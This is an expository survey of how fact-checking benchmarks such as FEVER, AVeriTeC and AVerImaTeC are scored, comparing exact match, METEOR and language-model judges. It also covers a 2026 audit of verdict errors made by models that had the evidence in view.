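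### Correct answers that did not match the label

Answers to HotpotQA questions can be any name, date or phrase, so a correct answer may fail exact match because of its wording. One question asks for the elevation range of a region, and the expected answer is "1,800 to 7,000 ft". A model that wrote "between 1,800 and 7,000 feet" would get no credit.

Yao and colleagues checked how often right answers were scored as incorrect under exact match. They sampled 50 answers scored correct and 50 scored incorrect from each of ReAct and chain of thought, and read all 200. Among the answers scored incorrect, 29% of ReAct's and 28% of chain of thought's were right but did not match the label exactly.

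If those shares held for all the failures, both methods would have answered nearly half of the questions correctly, instead of 27.4% and 29.4%. The samples are small, so the true share for either method could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 42%. Even 17% would add about 12 points to each score. The comparison between the two methods would change little, because exact match rejected correct answers at almost the same rate for both.

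This inspection covered question answering, so its percentages should not be applied to FEVER scores. A FEVER verdict must be one of three fixed labels, and the examples in the prompt show the model how to write them. A model that can follow the examples is unlikely to use other words.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more than these figures suggest. Wu and Cardie (2025), in *Reasoning Court*, asked a model the same 500 HotpotQA questions with two different prompts. Exact match was 0% when they simply requested an answer and 28.4% when they requested a short answer without explanation. A measure that gives partial credit for shared words rose from 11.1% to 41.8%. The 0% score therefore mainly reflected the length of the replies.

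### Llama's score of 2.0%

Wu and Cardie mainly study a method in which two ReAct agents investigate the same claim separately. Another language model then reads both investigations and picks the better-supported answer, or writes its own if neither is adequate. This model is part of the system being tested, and its answers are scored by exact match.

On 500 FEVER claims, GPT-4o mini scored 60.4% with standard prompting, 64.8% with ReAct and 74.0% with the full method. Much of the full method's gain over ReAct came from a more detailed prompt. With the original ReAct prompt, the full method scored 65.6%, 0.8 percentage points above ReAct alone. With the detailed prompt, the agents' answers were 70.0% correct before the judging step.

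Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on FEVER varied more, from 69.6% with chain of thought to 47.0% with ReAct. Some of that difference probably comes from runs that never finished. Switching to self-consistency when ReAct returned no answer raised the score to 54.0%, which suggests that ReAct failed to answer at least 7% of the claims. The comparison is uncertain because Wu and Cardie say they tested Claude on 100 questions from each dataset, but a single run on 100 claims cannot produce a score of 69.6%.

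Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had the lowest score, 2.0% on FEVER using ReAct. Random guessing among the three labels would give about 33%, as would writing "REFUTES" every time on a balanced set. To score 2.0% with valid labels, a model would have to identify the right label and give a different one almost every time.

More plausibly, Llama rarely submitted a valid label. If its valid labels were no more accurate than guesses, a score of 2.0% would mean that it gave valid labels for only about 6% of the claims, or fewer if they were more accurate than that.

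Wu and Cardie's observations support this explanation. They first tried Llama 3.2 11B, which produced unreasonable thoughts and invalid actions and often never gave an answer. They concluded that Llama could not work within the ReAct framework and left it out of their main experiments. They argued that the fault lay with Llama rather than their setup, because they had changed only the model.

The first conclusion is reasonable, but the argument about fault is weaker, because an unchanged setup can still suit some models better than others. Both the prompt and the action format came from work on a much larger model. The 2.0% result shows that Llama 3.1 8B could not complete this procedure, but it is almost no evidence of whether the model could tell a supported claim from a refuted one. Testing that would require a simpler answer format.

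A model that follows the format can still get the label wrong because it distinguishes "refuted" from NEI differently than FEVER does. One FEVER claim in Wu and Cardie's examples is that the video game *Civilization IV* "was hailed as a masterwork of filmmaking". One agent found nothing to connect the game with filmmaking and answered "REFUTES". The other answered "NOT ENOUGH INFO", which is FEVER's label, though many readers would agree with the first agent.

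### Converting FEVER to yes/no questions

Researchers can turn FEVER into a yes/no test. They usually drop the claims labeled "not enough info" (NEI), ask the model whether each remaining claim is true or supported, and treat "yes" as supported and "no" as refuted. The model then doesn't have to produce FEVER's label strings or distinguish NEI from the other two labels, a boundary that is disputed.

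In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) put 1,000 FEVER claims to prompted language models, 517 supported and 483 refuted. They dropped claims without annotated evidence because they thought nobody could know whether those were factual. For models that expose token probabilities, they looked for the first position in the reply with a word from either of two lists and calculated a score from the probabilities there. The "factual" list contained "A", "a" and three spellings of "yes", and the "not factual" list contained "B", "b" and three spellings of "no".

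`p = P(factual words) / (P(factual words) + P(non-factual words))`

If the reply contained no listed word, they set p to 0.5. This treats an unparsed answer as complete uncertainty, but 0.5 is also the boundary between the two verdicts, so the software still has to count the answer as one or the other when it calculates accuracy.

Another problem with the lists is that "a" is also an ordinary English word. Applied literally, the rule would count "This is a false claim" as an answer of "factual". This problem does not occur when a model begins its answer with its chosen letter.

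The version of ChatGPT that Guan and colleagues tested did not provide probabilities, so they converted its answer of "A" or "B" to 1 or 0. It judged 82.0% of the claims correctly when given no evidence and 94.4% when given the annotated evidence. Accuracy fell to 61.5% when they gave it ten random Wikipedia passages instead. Those passages alone would not have been enough to support or refute most of the claims, but the test had dropped the "not enough info" (NEI) label.

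Changing a claim into a question can alter its meaning, especially if the claim is negative. "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" could become "Did Magic Johnson not play for the Lakers?" An answer of "no" might then mean either that he did not play for them or that the claim is wrong. Quoting the claim unchanged after "Is the following claim true?" avoids this ambiguity.

In *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level*, Calvo-Bartolomé, Aldana and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to reword 50 supported and 50 refuted claims as questions, to test whether software could spot conflicting answers. The claim that *Beautiful* is a 2000 robot became "Is Beautiful a 2000 robot?" The answer was "no", with the explanation that *Beautiful* is a comedy-drama film released in 2000. That explanation shows why the claim is false, whereas "no" alone could mean either that the claim is false or only that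 nothing supports it.

The meaning of a bare "no" depends on the question, as the table shows. The last column gives the correct answer for an NEI claim, such as FEVER's "Shakira is Canadian".

| Question | What "no" means | Correct answer for an NEI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true? | The claim is false | Neither "yes" nor "no" |
| Does the passage support the claim? | The passage contradicts the claim or does not settle it | No |
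| Does the passage contradict the claim? | The passage supports the claim or does not settle it | No |

If a model is asked whether a claim is supported, the answer "no" covers both Refuted and NEI. An evaluator who keeps the NEI claims and asks only that question will give a score of 67% on a balanced test set to a model that always answers "no". Asking about both support and contradiction recovers all three labels, since two "no" answers mean NEI. This takes twice as many questions, and the evaluator has to decide what to do if a model answers "yes" to both.

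### Scores in 2026

Recent models score above 90% on the two-label version of FEVER when they are given the relevant document. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on claims about 200 Wikipedia documents. With the full text, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna scored about 92% and Alibaba's qwen3.8-flash scored 95.1%. The gpt-6-luna score covers one claim per document, so its margin of error is about four points and the gap between the models may not be meaningful. About 71% of the claims in the sample were supported, so always answering "yes" would get about the same percentage right.

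The researchers scored both models using answer probabilities, not string matching. They ran gpt-6-luna through an OpenAI interface that returns a probability for each permitted answer and generates no text. For qwen3.8-flash, they turned off reasoning mode and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token. The result of a first-token comparison may differ from the model's written answer.

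The question for gpt-6-luna was whether the passage supported the claim, so "no" covered both contradiction and missing evidence. Yao, Zhou and colleagues shortened the documents to a quarter of their length, which could remove the evidence for a true claim. "No" would then be the correct answer, but label accuracy would still count it as wrong. One shortening method, which deletes individual words, left some true claims with at most a fifth of the important words in their evidence. gpt-6-luna still answered "yes" for 56.0% of those claims. It may have relied on the remaining fragments or on information from its training, and label accuracy counts the answer as correct in either case.

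Supplying the right text also makes verification much easier. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compared systems on four other fact-checking datasets and found that replacing the systems' retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. A score of 95% with the document supplied is therefore not comparable with ReAct's 60.9%, because ReAct's model had to find its own evidence and choose among three labels.

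*I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) lists much lower scores on the three-label version. After FEVER's labels were mapped to "compliance levels", Qwen3 32B scored 62.0% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 44.0% on 1,800 test claims.

Both figures are doubtful measures of the models' ability. Two other methods in the same comparison have an accuracy of 50.2% and an F1 score of 0.223, the scores a system would get if it gave every claim the same label and half the claims had that label. Llama 3.3 70B therefore seems to have done worse than such a system would.

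The confidence figures are also strange. Qwen3 32B got 62.0% of its answers right, but its calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.823. A gap that large is possible only if the model was generally less confident when right than when wrong. A mistake in mapping the labels or recording the confidence seems more likely.

Climate-FEVER, a related dataset of real claims about the climate, has four labels: supported, refuted, NEI and disputed. According to *OpenFC* (2026), GPT-5.4 correctly labelled 78.0% of the supported claims and 56.5% of the refuted ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly labelled 81.5% and 50.6%. Both models correctly labelled less than a fifth of the NEI claims and less than a fifth of the disputed ones. Overall accuracy was 48.6% for GPT-5.4 and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A yes/no version of the dataset would have left out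 the NEI and disputed claims, on which both models did worst.

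## AVeriTeC: matching evidence by word overlap and by a model

FEVER can match evidence by page and line number because all of it comes from one copy of Wikipedia. On the open web, the same fact appears on many pages in different wordings, so a scorer has to compare the texts themselves. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) faced this problem when they built *AVeriTeC*, a benchmark of claims that had circulated in public. Its verdicts are fixed labels, as in FEVER, and are easy to compare, so the errors of string matching arise in scoring the evidence.

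### Claims, labels and evidence

The original dataset has 4,568 claims from articles by 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators extracted each claim and added any context it needed, such as the country in a claim about unemployment. They then turned the fact-checkers' reasoning into questions, 2.6 per claim on average, and answered them from web pages published before the claim. They could not use the fact-checking article as evidence.

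Another annotator, who saw only the claim and the question-answer pairs, chose a verdict. If this verdict differed from the first annotator's, new annotators repeated both steps. AVeriTeC excludes claims whose verdicts still differed.

AVeriTeC's labels are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. The last label covers claims on which sources disagree and claims that are technically true but omit important context. One example is "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years". According to the annotated evidence, emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472.3 million in 2017, but rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

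### Scoring evidence by word overlap

The original scorer joins each question to its answer and uses METEOR to compare the resulting text with the annotated pairs. Banerjee and Lavie published METEOR in 2005 as a measure for evaluating machine translation. It matches identical words, words with the same stem and synonyms from a dictionary, and in its standard form gives a score between 0 and 1.

`F = 10PR / (R + 9P)`

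`METEOR = F × (1 − 0.5 × (c / m)³)`

Here, m is the number of matched words, P is their share of the system's text, and R is their share of the annotated text. The matched words form c unbroken runs. Scattered matches form more runs, so they score lower than matching phrases.

The scorer next finds the one-to-one pairing of system and annotated pairs with the highest total METEOR score.

`evidence score = (total METEOR score of the best pairing) / (number of annotated pairs)`

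An unmatched annotated pair adds zero to the score. Only the system's first ten pairs count, and extra pairs within that limit do not lower the score. Replacing METEOR with exact match in this formula would give FEVER's evidence recall.

Finally, the scorer applies a threshold. A correct verdict counts only if the evidence score is at least 0.25.

`AVeriTeC score = (number of claims where v = r and evidence score ≥ 0.25) / N`

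As before, v is the system's verdict, r is the reference label and N is the number of claims.

One annotated question about the emissions claim is "What were the total gross U.S. greenhouse gas emissions in 2007?" The answer repeats most of the question and adds the figure, "7,371 MMT". Suppose a system returns this pair instead: "How much greenhouse gas did Americans release in 2007? About 7.4 billion tonnes." This pair gives the same fact with the figure rounded. Ignoring punctuation, the two texts share only "greenhouse gas" and "in 2007", which make up 4 of the system's 13 words and 4 of the annotators' 22. F is 0.19, and METEOR is 0.18. If the system's other pairs scored no higher, it would get no credit for a correct verdict on the claim.

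A false answer can score much higher. If the system copied the annotated wording but changed 7,371 to 2,371, the METEOR score would be 0.95, with 21 of the 22 words matching.

Human annotators would also have struggled to reach the threshold. When a second group wrote new evidence for 100 claims, their evidence scored an average of only 0.22 against the original. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that scores were often low because the annotators had used different sources to reach the same verdict, or had worded equivalent question-answer pairs differently. Their baseline system averaged 0.21, but its low scores were much more often due to wrong evidence.

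### Comparison with human ratings

The first AVeriTeC shared task, a competition held in 2024, attracted 21 teams, and the winner scored 63%. Participants also rated samples of one another's evidence from 1 to 5. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares 278 of these ratings with the METEOR-based evidence scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two measures put items in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.005 for coverage, meaning how much of the annotated evidence the system's evidence contained, and 0.008 for relevance to the claim.

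In one example, the annotated evidence for a claim about press freedom in China was about the Communist Party's daily instructions to the media. One system instead cited a survey in which nearly half of foreign correspondents reported interference, harassment and violence. A human rater gave this evidence full marks on every scale, but its METEOR-based score was low.

The other claim gave the starting salary of a British teacher as £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018. A system returned those figures as evidence, although the annotated figures were £21,588 and £23,720. The evidence scored high because the questions were worded alike. The human rater also gave it 5 out of 5 for coverage, so the human ratings are an imperfect standard too.

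The scorer could also be exploited. Submitting each of the baseline's questions three times raised its evidence score by two percentage points and its AVeriTeC score by half a point. The scorer could pair the copies of one question with several annotated questions, including some that would otherwise have gone unmatched.

### The 2025 change to a judge model

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) replaced METEOR with Ev2R, a scoring method that uses a language model as a judge. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) introduced the method to compare facts instead of words. The judge splits the system's evidence and the annotators' evidence into short factual statements. It then checks whether the system's evidence supports each of the annotators' statements, using only the texts supplied.

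`recall = (annotated facts that the system's evidence supports) / (annotated facts)`

A verdict now counted only if it was correct and recall exceeded 0.5. In the emissions example, a competent judge should accept "about 7.4 billion tonnes" and reject 2,371 million.

Ev2R can also measure precision, the share of the system's facts that the annotated evidence supports. The shared task left precision out so that systems could add background information without losing credit. It also left out Ev2R's other component, a trained classifier that estimates how strongly the evidence points to the correct label.

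That classifier was meant to help when a system's evidence differs from the annotated evidence but supports the same correct verdict. One claim in the *Ev2R* paper is that Nigeria ranks fifth in the world for money sent home by emigrants. Nigeria is seventh in the annotated evidence and sixth in the system's evidence, so both refute the claim, but the judge finds a mismatch. Recall alone therefore handles paraphrases better than it handles alternative evidence. The 2025 organisers illustrated METEOR's weakness with two ways to check a claim about drinking in South Africa, one using the country's rank in Africa and the other its consumption per person. Their new measure, strictly applied, would also reject one as a substitute for the other, because a figure in litres does not support a rank.

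The new scores agreed better with human ratings than METEOR had. Across 198 ratings from the 2025 task, the correlation was 0.404 for coverage and 0.244 for relevance, while METEOR's correlations had been near zero. But the systems and claims had also changed since 2024, so the new scorer may not explain all of the improvement.

In *Ev2R*, Akhtar and colleagues made a fairer comparison by applying several scorers to the 278 ratings from 2024. These are the scorers' correlations with coverage.

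| Scorer | Correlation with human coverage ratings |
|---|---|
| METEOR with one-to-one pairing | 0.005 |
| METEOR without the pairing | 0.229 |
| Ev2R with GPT-4o | 0.321 |
| Ev2R with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.341 |

Most of the improvement on coverage came from dropping the pairing step, which suggests that word overlap was only part of the problem. But on relevance, METEOR without the pairing step reached only 0.062, compared with 0.297 for Ev2R with GPT-4o.

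Changes in wording also affected the judge's scores. Replacing words with synonyms lowered Ev2R's recall by 11.3% and METEOR by 8.2%. Adding redundant sentences lowered METEOR by 26.2% but hardly affected Ev2R's recall.

### Changes in the ranking

Ullrich and Drchal, who built the winning system, published the organisers' results for the same 2025 entries under both methods in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025). The table also includes the average human ratings for coverage, with ranks among the seven listed entries in brackets.

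| System | METEOR-based score | Ev2R-based score | Human coverage rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 0.41 (5th) | 0.33 (1st) | 3.6 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 (4th) | 0.27 (2nd) | 2.9 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.16 (7th) | 0.25 (3rd) | 2.9 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 (3rd) | 0.24 (4th) | 2.9 |
| EFC | 0.49 (2nd) | 0.20 (5th) | 2.7 |
| Checkmate | 0.38 (6th) | 0.20 (6th) | 2.1 |
| Baseline | 0.50 (1st) | 0.20 (7th) | not rated |

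The baseline fell from first to last, and Yellow Flash rose from last to third. The threshold changed along with the measure, so the table does not isolate the effect of the judge, but the human ratings agree better with the new order. An eighth entry, OldJoe, is missing from the comparison. It had the lowest Ev2R-based score, 0.15, but a higher coverage rating, 2.4, than Checkmate. Each system received only about 28 ratings, too few to separate systems with similar averages.

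The winning score fell from 63% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the 2025 task had new claims and a different evidence test. It also required systems to run openly available models on a single graphics processor, in an average of one minute per claim.

### Claims without a clear verdict

Systems did poorly on the two less common labels under both methods. In 2024, the average score was 0.06 both on claims labelled "not enough evidence" and on those labelled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". In 2025, the averages were 0.03 and 0.02, and no system scored above 0.10 on either label. Only about 42 and 17 of the 1,000 test claims had these labels, respectively, so the best result on conflicting evidence, 0.06, represents a single claim.

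Weak retrieval explains only part of this. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues gave their original baseline the annotated evidence, its F1 score was 0.74 on refuted claims, 0.59 on "not enough evidence" and 0.15 on conflicting evidence. The baseline chose the conflicting label whenever it classified one question-answer pair as supporting the claim and another as refuting it, and it often misclassified harmless context as refutation.

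The competition also gave teams little reason to work on these labels. In 2024, the team Papelo barred its system from using either label because its model chose them too often, and the system still finished fifth. On the 2025 test set, a system that never used them would lose credit on at most 5.9% of the claims as a result.

The evidence threshold also causes difficulty because it applies to every label, unlike FEVER's evidence requirement. A system that correctly concludes there is too little evidence must still ask questions similar to the annotators', some of which have the answer "No answer could be found".

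### Claims with images in 2026

The 2026 shared task used AVerImaTeC, a dataset of 1,297 real-world claims that combine text with images. The task kept AVeriTeC's four labels and the rule that a correct verdict counts only with adequate evidence, but set the recall threshold at 0.3. If the annotated evidence includes an image, the judge also rates the similarity of the system's image from 0 to 10, and a score below 8 cancels the match.

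*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the HUMANE team won with a score of 0.5455. The runner-up, ADA-AGGR, scored 0.5369, and the baseline scored 0.1136. HUMANE's lead over ADA-AGGR amounts to three of the 352 test claims.

The evidence scores are too uncertain for such a small difference to be meaningful. When two people rated the coverage of the same evidence, their ratings had a correlation of 0.499. The correlation between the judge and human raters was 0.310 overall and only 0.06 for HUMANE's evidence. HUMANE submitted only text, while some of the annotated evidence included images. Raters often considered the text sufficient, but the judge had to compare it with the annotated evidence. The judge may therefore have given HUMANE too little credit, so the low correlation is not a reason to think its win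 was undeserved.

The less common labels remained difficult. HUMANE scored 0.00 on "not enough evidence" and 0.29 on conflicting evidence, or two claims out of seven.

### The costs of using a judge

METEOR takes little compute and gives the same score every time. Ev2R requires running a language model on each system's evidence for each claim, or about 8,000 sets of evidence for the eight entries in 2025.

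The choice of judge also matters, especially for recall, the only part of the scorer that the shared tasks use. *Ev2R* compared recall with whether human raters reached the annotated verdict from the system's evidence. On AVeriTeC, the correlation was 0.314 with GPT-4o as the judge, 0.128 with Llama 3.1 70B and −0.190 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini tended to give higher scores to evidence that led people to a verdict other than the annotated one. The paper nevertheless concluded that the choice of judge had only a limited effect on the scorer's overall performance.

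A proprietary judge may also change, because providers alter their models. This makes results impossible to reproduce, which is partly why the 2025 organisers barred competitors from running proprietary models. Google's proprietary Gemini had scored the original experiments on the AVerImaTeC dataset, so Cao and colleagues replaced it with Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model. Anyone can keep a copy of that version and rerun the scoring, but scores from different judges are still not comparable.

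A METEOR score is also easier to explain than a judge model's score, because anyone can list the words that matched. The judge model's output can show which facts it marked as supported, but it can't reliably explain why. Publishing those decisions with the scores would at least let competitors find mistakes like the one in the Nigeria example.

Despite these drawbacks, a tested judge model is the better choice for AVeriTeC, because the original METEOR-based scores were almost unrelated to human ratings of the evidence. The judge model's scores agree only moderately with those ratings, so they are better for finding large differences between systems than for ranking systems that perform similarly.

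## A 2026 audit of verdicts lost after the evidence was found

One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions workers have made to their country's prosperity. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Martin Pavlíček and colleagues at the University of Ostrava gave a language model this claim and the annotated Wikipedia sentence, which says that the holiday honours those contributions. The model marked the sentence as refuting the claim and concluded the same in its written reasoning, but gave the verdict "supported". A program that checked the reply found no supporting passage behind this verdict and replaced it with "not enough information" (NEI), which was also wrong.

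The model had to enter its verdict in a separate field of a form, so the software had no sentence to interpret and string matching did not cause this error. The software read the field correctly, but the field contradicted the rest of the reply. Structured formats such as JSON prevent many extraction failures, but they control only the form of an answer. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with models that take orders. Enforcing a fixed JSON structure changed the share of replies with the right meaning from 83.0% to 81.3% for one model and from 31.7% to 36.0% for another. Neither change was statistically significant.

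*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) calls this kind of contradiction a "reasoning reversal". Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) print the prompt in a companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* It asks for the verdict before the reasoning, which may contribute to the reversals. A model writes its reply from start to finish, so if its reasoning leads to a different verdict, it has already written the first one. The researchers did not test the opposite order. Judge models that compare two answers can do something similar. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that these models opened with the letter of one answer and then argued for the other in up to 5.5% of pairs.

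### The form and the checks

The audit used 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. The three labels are about equally common in the two Wikipedia sets. Of the AVeriTeC claims, 66 are refuted, 21 supported, 7 NEI and 6 conflicting.

The main model was Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. For each claim, it received up to eight passages and returned a verdict, a justification, and an estimate of how much of the claim the evidence covered. It also had to state whether each passage supported or refuted the claim, and how confident it was. A program then checked the reply against four rules and changed the verdict to NEI if it failed any of them. The rules were meant to keep the system from asserting anything it could not trace to a passage.

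The form offered "conflicting evidence" as a fourth verdict. FEVER and FEVER 2.0 have no such label, so on those datasets the researchers counted that verdict as NEI. A model that answered "conflicting evidence" on an NEI claim therefore got credit, although conflicting evidence and missing evidence are different findings.

The researchers recorded operational failures separately from abstentions. A failure is a reply that breaks the required format or a search procedure that does not finish within its limits. It always counts as incorrect, whereas an abstention is a verdict and is correct if the reference label is NEI. Treating failures as NEI would have given a broken system credit for about a third of the Wikipedia claims on which it failed and made it look cautious. The least reliable search procedure failed on 27 of the 93 FEVER 2.0 claims. Llama's score of 2.0% in Wu and Cardie's tests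 would be easier to interpret if they had reported failures separately.

A strict format does lose some correct answers. In a later test on 714 new claims, 38 replies reached the length limit before the model finished reasoning about its verdict. Each had stated a verdict at the start, but the software rejected the incomplete form. Accepting those verdicts would have added 14 correct answers, or 37% of the 38, which is little better than guessing among three labels.

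### Thirty-three claims with the evidence in view

In the main test, the system searched small collections built from the annotators' evidence, which made the evidence easy to find, so that most of the remaining errors would have other causes. A single search gave the model complete annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy was 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC.

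The most common error was a final verdict of NEI when the reference label was "supported" or "refuted". This happened on 34 claims, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model answered NEI on 15 of the 33. On the other 18, it gave a different verdict and the rules changed it to NEI. A table of final verdicts would have made all 33 look like excessive caution by the model.

The rules changed 24 verdicts across all 293 claims, including the 18 above.

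| Rule | Requirement | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | The model marked at least one passage as agreeing with its verdict, with confidence of 0.6 or more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | For "supported", the model reported that the evidence covers the whole claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | The verdict is "conflicting" exactly when passages point both ways | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
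| Attribution | For claims about what someone said, a second model call confirms the speaker, the statement and its time | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

On the two Wikipedia datasets, the rules made almost no difference to accuracy. On AVeriTeC they lowered it from 71.0% to 65.0%, just below the 66% that a program would score by always answering "refuted". This comparison understates the system's performance, since its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each label, was 57.6%, while that program's would be 25%.

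The six-point loss arose because the rules removed nine correct verdicts and corrected three wrong ones. If the rules were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 15% of the time. When the system was run on a much larger collection of archived web pages for the same AVeriTeC claims, the rules removed 14 correct verdicts and corrected one wrong one, which makes chance a much less likely explanation.

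The attribution rule caused most of the losses, partly because of a string-matching error. The rule was triggered by reporting words such as "said", "announced" and "declared", so it applied to a claim that Milwaukee County's first coronavirus case "had been declared" by a certain date, and blocked a correct refutation. It also applied to the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", because the software misclassified "states" as a verb. In addition, the second model call required an explicit denial to refute a claim about what someone had said.

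In a similar case involving a different rule, the companion study tested a claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP against three annotated figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. Three models, asked directly, all answered "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues also tried six versions of a procedure in which some models propose evidence and another checks it. One rule allowed numerical comparisons only if they used a time period stated in the claim. The claim stated none, so all six versions abstained.

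Five of the 18 changed verdicts followed the Labor Day pattern. In each, the reasoning led to "refuted", the verdict field contained "supported", and the stance rule changed the verdict to NEI. The rule correctly detected a contradiction but discarded useful information. Taking the verdict from the model's assessments of the passages would have given the reference label in all five cases.

In most of its 15 abstentions, the model required more explicit evidence than the annotators did. On AVeriTeC, it did not accept a claim's origin on a satirical website as a refutation, and in one case it did not calculate a percentage from two given counts. On a Wikipedia claim, it did not accept the description of *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film as proof that the film was not horror. FEVER's annotators reasoned similarly when they labelled "Shakira is Canadian" NEI. Some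 of the abstentions may therefore be reasonable answers to claims whose labels are doubtful.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed these explanations after examining the replies and the evidence, and no independent human reviewer validated them. The division into 15 abstentions and 18 changed verdicts is more reliable, because the researchers calculated it directly from the saved replies.

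### Ten models on the same passages

To test whether these problems were specific to one model, the researchers gave ten models the same passages for each claim. This test used an earlier prompt and did not include the attribution rule. The accuracy columns are in per cent, and the next two columns cover the 215 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted".

| Model | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Ended as NEI | Of these, changed by rules | Net effect of rules on all correct verdicts |
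|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80.0 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 17 | 10 | +4 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 83.0 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 37 | 10 | −4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 84.0 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 28 | 8 | −3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 79.6 | 60.0 | 50 | 7 | −6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 80.0 | 62.4 | 64.0 | 44 | 9 | −7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 72.0 | 60.2 | 53.0 | 82 | 3 | 0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 80.0 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 60 | 5 | +3 |
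| gpt-oss 20B | 85.0 | 78.5 | 60.0 | 43 | 4 | −2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 81.0 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 75 | 21 | −15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.0 | 73.1 | 48.0 | 40 | 8 | −5 |

The effect of the rules depended on how each model filled in the form. Muse Glimmer often answered "supported" but reported too little coverage, and the coverage rule alone changed 15 of its verdicts. But for nine of the ten models, the model itself gave most of the NEI answers in the table. The researchers did not check whether the passages in this test were sufficient, so some of these answers may have been justified.

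Contradictions like the one in the Labor Day reply occurred in eight of the ten models. In 27 replies, the verdict field gave one definite label while every passage the model had assessed with confidence supported the other. The passage assessments matched the reference label in 19 of the 27, which included all 14 replies from the three Qwen models but only 5 of the 13 from other models. Taking the verdict from the passages would therefore work well for Qwen but poorly for the others.

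The smallest model had the fewest claims that ended as NEI. The companion study found a similar pattern on 300 other AVeriTeC claims, where Qwen 3.5 9B was right on 186 and the 27B version on 156. The larger model answered NEI much more often. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men, so the larger model abstained, while the smaller one answered "supported", which matched the reference label. The larger model's answer is defensible because the prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim. Pavlíček and colleagues had also developed the prompt with the 9B model, which may have given that model an advantage.

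### Different verdicts on identical requests

The researchers ran the main test a second time with the same settings, including a temperature of zero (temperature controls randomness in a model's output). All 293 requests were identical to those in the first run, but 20 verdicts changed. Seven correct answers became wrong and four wrong answers became correct, so the total number of correct answers fell only from 215 to 212. Two runs with similar accuracy can therefore differ in many individual verdicts.

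The cause is uncertain. The server reused stored results from earlier requests, which may have affected later replies, but the researchers did not isolate this effect. Some other pairs of runs matched exactly, including two on the 714 new claims.

Judge models also change some verdicts between runs at temperature zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 2.8% of verdicts flipped for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7% for four judge models over ten runs. The main judge's flips largely cancelled out, and the same models stayed at the top of its ranking in every run.

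The Ostrava researchers do not treat differences of up to four percentage points between search methods as evidence that one is better. This caution applies less to the six-point loss on AVeriTeC, which was measured by comparing verdicts before and after the rules within the same run.

### Larger collections and new claims

The small collections made retrieval unrealistically easy. When the system searched all of FEVER's Wikipedia copy and the archived web pages for AVeriTeC, accuracy fell to 62.0% on FEVER, 57.0% on FEVER 2.0 and 36.0% on AVeriTeC. More complex search procedures used several times as many model calls but did not restore the lost accuracy.

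On the Wikipedia datasets, almost all the loss was on NEI claims. The model labelled 49 of these 65 claims correctly with the small collections, but only 14 with the full ones. For 39 of the 65, the small collections contained nothing about the subject, which made NEI an easy answer. When given related passages, the model usually chose "supported" or "refuted". The researchers did not check whether the new passages justified those verdicts, so some of the apparent errors may come from incomplete annotation.

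On AVeriTeC, the model often did not receive the evidence. Annotators had cited pages for 99 claims, and the model received all of the cited pages for only 6 of them. The finding that most errors occur after retrieval therefore applies only when the evidence is easy to find.

The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, and had read its errors on FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC when writing earlier rules. They switched those rules off for the audit but could not measure the effect of having seen the claims. On the 714 new Wikipedia claims, the system scored 63.4% on FEVER and 52.4% on FEVER 2.0 with the full collection, fairly close to its earlier results. They did not run this check for AVeriTeC, where the rules did the most damage and the two rarest labels together have only 13 claims.

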